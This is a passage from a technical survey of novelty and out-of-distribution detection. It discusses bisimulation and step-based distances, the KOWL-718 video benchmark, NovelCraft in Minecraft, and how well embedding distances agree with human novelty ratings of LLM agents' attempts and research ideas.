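*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a metric to reward exploration. It prevents the collapse by replacing the actual rewards with random draws from a learned reward distribution, whose variance can't reach zero. This improved exploration in mazes and robot-arm tasks. But where all true rewards are zero, the distance this method guarantees comes from the randomness. With a standard deviation of 0.1, two draws differ by 0.11 on average even when both come from the same state. This keeps training going, but the guaranteed distance doesn't indicate which states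 are new.

All these encoders learn from rewards and transitions in the old world. The agent has no such data for a state unlike any it has seen, so the encoder has to extrapolate, and it may already have discarded the feature that matters. If nothing in the sky has ever affected the reward on a motorway, a falling object may get nearly the same vector as a cloud. Changed rules are also hard to detect, because the encoder gives a familiar picture the same vector whatever happens next. An agent could instead measure its prediction error in the bisimulation space, which would give less weight to irrelevant surprises. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add a similar exploration reward, but they use it to guide learning, not to detect changes.

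### Distances measured in steps

Training can also give distances a fixed unit. Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, score a state by its average distance to its nearest neighbours on record, in a space that an encoder and a world model learn together. One term of the training loss is

$$\max\big(\lVert z_t - z_{t+1}\rVert - \omega,\; 0\big),$$

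which penalises consecutive states that are more than $\omega$ apart. Another term pushes states away from each other, so that they don't all shrink to one point.

If every step covers a distance of at most $\omega$, the triangle inequality implies that $n$ steps cover at most $n\omega$. A new state more than $3\omega$ from every recorded state is therefore more than three steps away from all of them. A user could choose such a threshold before seeing any novelty, and its meaning wouldn't depend on the encoder's arbitrary scale.

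But the constraint is only a penalty on transitions the agent has already made, so nothing ensures that it holds for unfamiliar images. Tao and colleagues did not test the score as a detector. They used it to guide exploration in mazes and a control task, where it took fewer steps than strong alternatives. Steps also measure how hard a state is to reach rather than how much it matters, so a step from the floor into lava covers at most $\omega$, the same as a step along a corridor.

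## Do computed scores agree with independent judgements of what is novel?

Feature distances, prediction errors and learned metrics all give a new state a score. Checking whether that score is right requires an independent judgement of the same states. Researchers get this from class labels, the hidden state of a simulator, or people's ratings of novelty.

These judges also make mistakes, which limits how well a score can appear to perform. Suppose a detector ranks every truly novel photograph above every familiar one, but a tenth of the photographs labelled "novel" show familiar things. On average, the mislabelled photographs rank the same as the other familiar ones, so the AUROC is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, even though the detector made no errors.

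A judgement can also rely on a method too similar to the score's to be an independent check. For example, a detector might agree with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's CLIP-based sorting of novel datasets only because its encoder and CLIP fail to capture the same differences.

### Labels for human activities

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), the video work that AlShami and colleagues criticised, applied the framework to programs that name the activity in a video clip. The world is all human activities, and the label on each clip stands in for the oracle's answer. Experience is the sequence in which the experiment presents the clips.

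At the observation level, they name Euclidean distance between pixel values as the usual dissimilarity measure, but warn that it registers every change, relevant or not. If a smart camera outputs feature vectors instead of images, a measure based on cosine similarity could replace it. Inside the agent, any measure that suits the encoded clips can be used. They give no formula for the world dissimilarity, writing that it is "never truly known" and that training on labels approximates it.

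Their benchmark, KOWL-718, comes from Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips that grew from 400 activities to 600 and then 700. The benchmark starts with 409 activities and adds the other 309 in ten increments of 14 to 46 each. It has about 631,000 training clips and 69,000 test clips. At each increment, the program first judges the new clips without help, then receives all, half or none of the labels for the new training clips.

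The team used two encoders, X3D (a convolutional network) and TimeSformer (a transformer). Both had learned from the labels of the original 400 activities, and neither changed afterwards. On top of the features, the team trained one of two detectors:

- A small classifier flags a clip when its output probabilities fail a threshold. The team set this threshold on known clips held back from training and accepted an error of 10%.
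- A Gaussian mixture describes each activity as several clusters of feature vectors and flags a clip whose log-density is too low.

Accuracy was a misleading measure of detection. In the sixth increment, 4,892 of the 5,055 test clips show known activities, so a program that never reports a novelty would be 96.8% accurate. The Gaussian mixture that received all the labels almost never reported one. The team also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer. The small classifiers were the best detectors by this measure, but the team still found their performance unsatisfactory.

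The accepted error of 10% would be a problem even for a detector that missed no novel clips. If the known clips in the sixth increment behaved like the calibration clips, the detector would flag about 489 of them along with all 163 novel ones, and only a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

The team also tested whether a program could sort the unfamiliar clips into groups that match the new activities, using normalised mutual information (0 for unrelated groupings, 1 for identical ones). Most scores were below 0.1 and none exceeded 0.4. The best score came from a Gaussian mixture that received no labels after the start. It was also the quickest to report a novelty, possibly because it tended to output "unknown".

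Part of the difficulty comes from the encoders. The classifier became less accurate at naming activities over the increments, even when it received every new label, and the team concluded that the features did not generalise to the new activities. The experiments don't show whether measuring distance to stored clips would have worked better. The team had tried the distance-based Extreme Value Machine but dropped it because it was slow and named the starting activities poorly. With TimeSformer features, its answers had a correlation of 0.49 with the true labels, against 0.72 for the small classifier. The team noted that the Extreme Value Machine might still have detected novelty better.

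### What a new label leaves out

Judging by labels makes any two different activities equally dissimilar, so brushing hair is as far from ironing hair as it is from swimming with dolphins.

The labels also depend on how finely the activities are divided. Some clips labelled "brushing hair" in Kinetics-400 are labelled "combing hair" in Kinetics-700, which has separate labels for using a brush and using a comb. Prijatelj and colleagues give every clip its most recent label, which is probably why their starting set has more than 400 activities.

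Anything new that leaves the activity unchanged counts as familiar, such as a dancer in a shirt of a colour never seen before or a person walking three dogs at once. They call these *nuisance novelties* and mark a detector wrong if it flags one. To test how well the encoders tolerate such changes, they altered familiar clips in six ways. Both encoders classified the activities less accurately, especially when the clips were rotated or had their colours inverted. An upside-down clip may well be an observation novelty under the framework, so a label-based test can penalise a detector for correctly flagging novelty at the observation level.

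In most of the evaluation, an activity also counts as novel until the program receives its label, however many clips of it the program has seen. If the program gets no labels, an activity introduced in the first increment is still novel in the tenth. Under the framework's definition, one earlier clip would have made it familiar, because the framework's record includes unlabelled clips. The benchmark therefore tests whether a program can recognise that it has no label for an activity, which is useful but doesn't show whether it can detect novelty as the framework defines it.

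### The true state of a simulated world

A simulator stores the position of every object, so an experimenter can tell what an image contains without labelling it by hand. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used a modified version of the video game Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and builds a pogo stick. At each step they saved the agent's view and a text file listing every object and its position. In some episodes they changed the game in one of 53 ways. Fifty-one of these changes inserted an object that the normal task lacks, such as a jukebox or TNT. The other two were a fence around the trees and a new species of tree.

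An inserted jukebox exists from the start of the episode, but the agent may be facing away from it. To find out which images show the object, the team rebuilt each view in a 3D graphics program and counted the pixels the object covers. An image counted as novel only if the object covered at least 1% of it, roughly a 26 by 26 pixel square in a 256 by 256 image. Of the 20,988 images from changed test episodes, 3,530 met this threshold. All 20,988 come from a novel world in the framework's terms, but the test leaves out the five in six where the novelty was invisible or nearly so.

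The team treated four of the 53 changes as normal, used five for tuning and tested on the other 44. The best detector, NDCC, trains a classifier so that each normal class forms a Gaussian cluster in feature space, then scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The autoencoder reconstructs the image in small patches and averages the errors. ODIN and the ensemble use a classifier's confidence, and the one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal feature vectors. Each cell gives two results, the first from training on about 7,000 images and the second from adding about 126,000 more images of the unchanged game.

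| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate when 95% of novel images are caught | Novel images caught when 80% of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 0.81 / 0.75 | 53% / 91% | 3% / 3% |
| ODIN | 0.66 / 0.70 | 59% / 100% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0.58 / 0.69 | 90% / 78% | 5% / 3% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.59 / 0.55 | 100% / 100% | 6% / 3% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.58 / 0.58 | 100% / 90% | 0% / 0% |

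No threshold makes any of these detectors usable, even one with an AUROC of 0.81. To catch 95% of the novel images, even the best detector flags more than half of the normal ones. If four out of five alarms have to be correct, no detector catches more than 6% of the novel images. (The last column assumes that a quarter of all images are novel.) More normal data did not reliably help, and it made NDCC worse, possibly because nearly all the extra images belonged to one class.

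Feeney and colleagues plotted NDCC's scores against the share of novel pixels and found that new objects were clearly easier to detect when they filled the image than when they were small. We would expect the same of the autoencoder, because its score averages the error over about 60 patches per image. An object that fills one patch and makes that patch's error ten times as large raises the average by only 15%.

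The result supports Boult and colleagues' prediction about small parts of a scene. The test is fair because the labels came from the simulator and a pixel count, not from the detectors' mistakes. But even without the framework, most people would have expected small objects to be harder to detect.

### Symbols instead of pictures

An inserted object is trivial to find in the text files, because a word such as "jukebox" has never occurred in them before. A rule that flags unknown words would beat every image detector in the table. The rule works only because the game's programmers gave each kind of object its own name, and an encoder is supposed to learn that kind of representation.

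For a fairer comparison, Feeney and colleagues hid the unknown words and tested four changes that affect how the game unfolds: the fences, the new trees, a thief and a character who helps the agent. Their symbolic detector uses the previous two or five steps to predict what the agent carries, holds and has in front of it, and its score is the prediction error. The visual detector is the autoencoder, and the combined detector rescales both scores and adds them. Each episode gets the highest score of any of its steps. The table shows the versions that use the previous five steps.

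| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate when 95% of novel episodes are caught | Novel episodes caught when 95% of alarms are correct | Average delay at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.82 | 69% | 66% | 14 steps |
| Symbolic | 0.82 | 88% | 5% | 33 steps |
| Combined | 0.85 | 66% | 75% | 13 steps |

The symbolic detector receives exact facts about the state, without a camera or encoder, yet it was no better than the visual detector and much worse at the strict threshold. Accurate state information is therefore not enough without a good dissimilarity function. The symbolic detector also received only about two dozen variables, so it may have missed changes elsewhere in the world. The advantage of combining the two detectors is uncertain because the test appears to have included only 67 normal episodes, given that all the false positive rates are multiples of 1/67.

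The simulator shows where the jukebox is, but not whether it matters to the task. Feeney and colleagues decided that a jukebox is novel and that an anvil, which they had put among the normal classes, is not. Episode length gives some indication of relevance. Most normal episodes took 45 to 56 steps. The range widened to 29–72 steps with the fences or the new trees, and was 32–56 with inserted objects. Many of the inserted objects probably made little difference to building a pogo stick, and a dissimilarity function tied to that task might rightly ignore them.

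### People's ratings of an agent's attempts

Human ratings, unlike labels, can record degrees of novelty, and raters can disregard differences they consider superficial. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, collected ratings of language-model agents' attempts at ten machine-learning competitions. In each attempt, an agent proposes a plan, writes code and debugs it until it produces a valid score. Three annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 (routine) to 4 (a fundamentally new way of framing the problem), comparing each attempt with all earlier ones in the same run. These earlier attempts correspond to experience in the framework.

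The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team encoded the plan and code of each attempt as a vector with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a text encoder, and computed four scores. The nearest-neighbour score is the smallest cosine distance to any earlier vector, which corresponds to the framework's minimum. The others are the distance to the centroid (the average of the earlier vectors), the average distance to the earlier vectors, and a score based on a graph. For comparison, the team asked language models to rate the attempts using the annotators' instructions.

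| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as the rater | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Centroid | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Average distance | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Graph | −0.33 | −0.43 to −0.22 |

Distance to the nearest neighbour did best among the distances, which supports the framework's choice of a minimum. Suppose an agent has tried two decision-tree methods and one neural network, and now submits nearly the same neural network again. If its distance is 0.05 to the earlier network and 0.6 to each decision-tree method, the minimum is 0.05 but the average is 0.42. An annotator would call the attempt routine, and only the minimum reflects that. However, the nearest neighbour's lead over the centroid is small, and the confidence intervals overlap.

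The graph score failed because it rises with familiarity. The graph links two attempts if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.4, and a new attempt's score is 1 plus an amount for its links. An attempt unlike any earlier one has no links, so it gets the lowest possible score. Bhushan and colleagues add that an attempt with many links may be a creative combination of earlier ideas. Reversing the sign would give a correlation of 0.33, still the weakest of the four.

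Counting links also ignores how close the neighbours are. If each link adds 1 to a base score of 1, an attempt that exactly copies one earlier attempt and resembles none of the other eight scores 2, while one loosely similar to all nine scores 10. The cutoff of 0.4 may also be too low. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) points out that the vectors from many encoders occupy a narrow cone, which inflates cosine similarities. If nearly all pairs of attempts at one competition have similarities above 0.4, an attempt's score is little more than a count of the attempts before it.

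An attempt's position in the run could affect the other results too. Human ratings of novelty tend to fall as a run goes on, because agents settle on one approach and refine it. The nearest-neighbour distance also tends to fall, because each new attempt has more earlier attempts to be close to. Some of the correlation of 0.64 may therefore come from position alone, which can be measured without an encoder. Comparing only attempts at the same position would show how much.

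A rank correlation shows that larger distances tend to go with higher ratings, but not which distance separates a routine attempt from a new one. When Bhushan and colleagues compared attempts with thousands of human solutions, they used distance to find the most similar solutions, then had GPT-5 judge how each attempt differed from them. They worried that distance alone would confuse superficial differences with real ones.

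They tested this procedure by giving it solutions to the wrong competition. These received an average novelty score of 2.39 out of 4, compared with 1.42 for GPT-5's attempts at the right one. The high score is correct, because a program for grading essays is unlike any previous program for classifying leaves, but it is useless for classifying leaves. Novelty was also nearly unrelated to success, as in CartPole. Correlations between changes in rated novelty and changes in performance from one attempt to the next ranged from −0.11 to 0.06.

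### From one domain to another

The same kind of distance matches human judgements less well on other material. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), scores from three text encoders had correlations of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.16 with experts' ratings of how novel research ideas are. In *StructSim* (2026), people chose which of two ideas was more similar to a third. Cosine-style comparisons of embeddings matched the majority's choice in 51% to 56% of 233 cases. Guessing would match about half, and with that many cases, most of these results are indistinguishable from it.

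A rough conversion puts the correlations on a similar scale. If scores and ratings together follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation $r$, the score orders a random pair of items as people do with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} .$$

That gives 55% to 61% for the research ideas and just over 70% for the nearest-neighbour distance on machine-learning attempts. The attempts were probably easier to compare because each run deals with a single problem and changes of method show up in the code.

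*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) applies one measure to three domains, with 30 creative and 30 uncreative samples in each. A language model extracts five concepts from each text, and the score is based on the cosine distances between their embeddings. Creative samples should score higher, but they did so in only one domain. Stories by human experts averaged 0.447 and stories by language models 0.421. Unconventional and conventional solutions to problems both averaged 0.402, while accepted research ideas averaged 0.420 and rejected ones 0.435. The measure compares the concepts within a text with each other, not with a record of earlier texts, so these results test embedding distance but not the framework's formula.

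Combining several distances can improve agreement with independent judgements. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) compares novelty scores with tags that other scientists gave the papers, such as "New Finding" and "New Drug Target". Scores based on a single distance had the expected relationship with only a few of the tags, and a combination of network, semantic and hierarchical distances fitted the tags better. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) also reports a significant association between a score built from embedding distances and experts' labels of which papers were novel. A significant association can still be too weak to classify individual papers.

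Part of the trouble is that people use "novel" to mean several things. *GENIE* (2026) objects that single-number measures, including average cosine distance and a gzip compression ratio, don't show which aspect of novelty they capture. *InnoGym* (2025) keeps the framework's idea of distance to known solutions but computes it without an embedding. An AI agent summarises each solution in a standard form and scores the differences in method along a few dimensions, which somebody still has to choose. The team checks the resulting distances against human judgements.

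The video, Minecraft and machine-learning studies all found scores that carry some information about novelty, but none found a score and threshold that could reliably tell whether a single case was novel. Together, their results aren't evidence for a general metric either, because the best score was a classifier's output for the videos, a Mahalanobis distance for the Minecraft images and a nearest-neighbour distance for the machine-learning attempts. To show that one distance works across domains, researchers would have to choose the encoder, distance and threshold rule in one domain, then apply all three unchanged in another where an independent judge is available.
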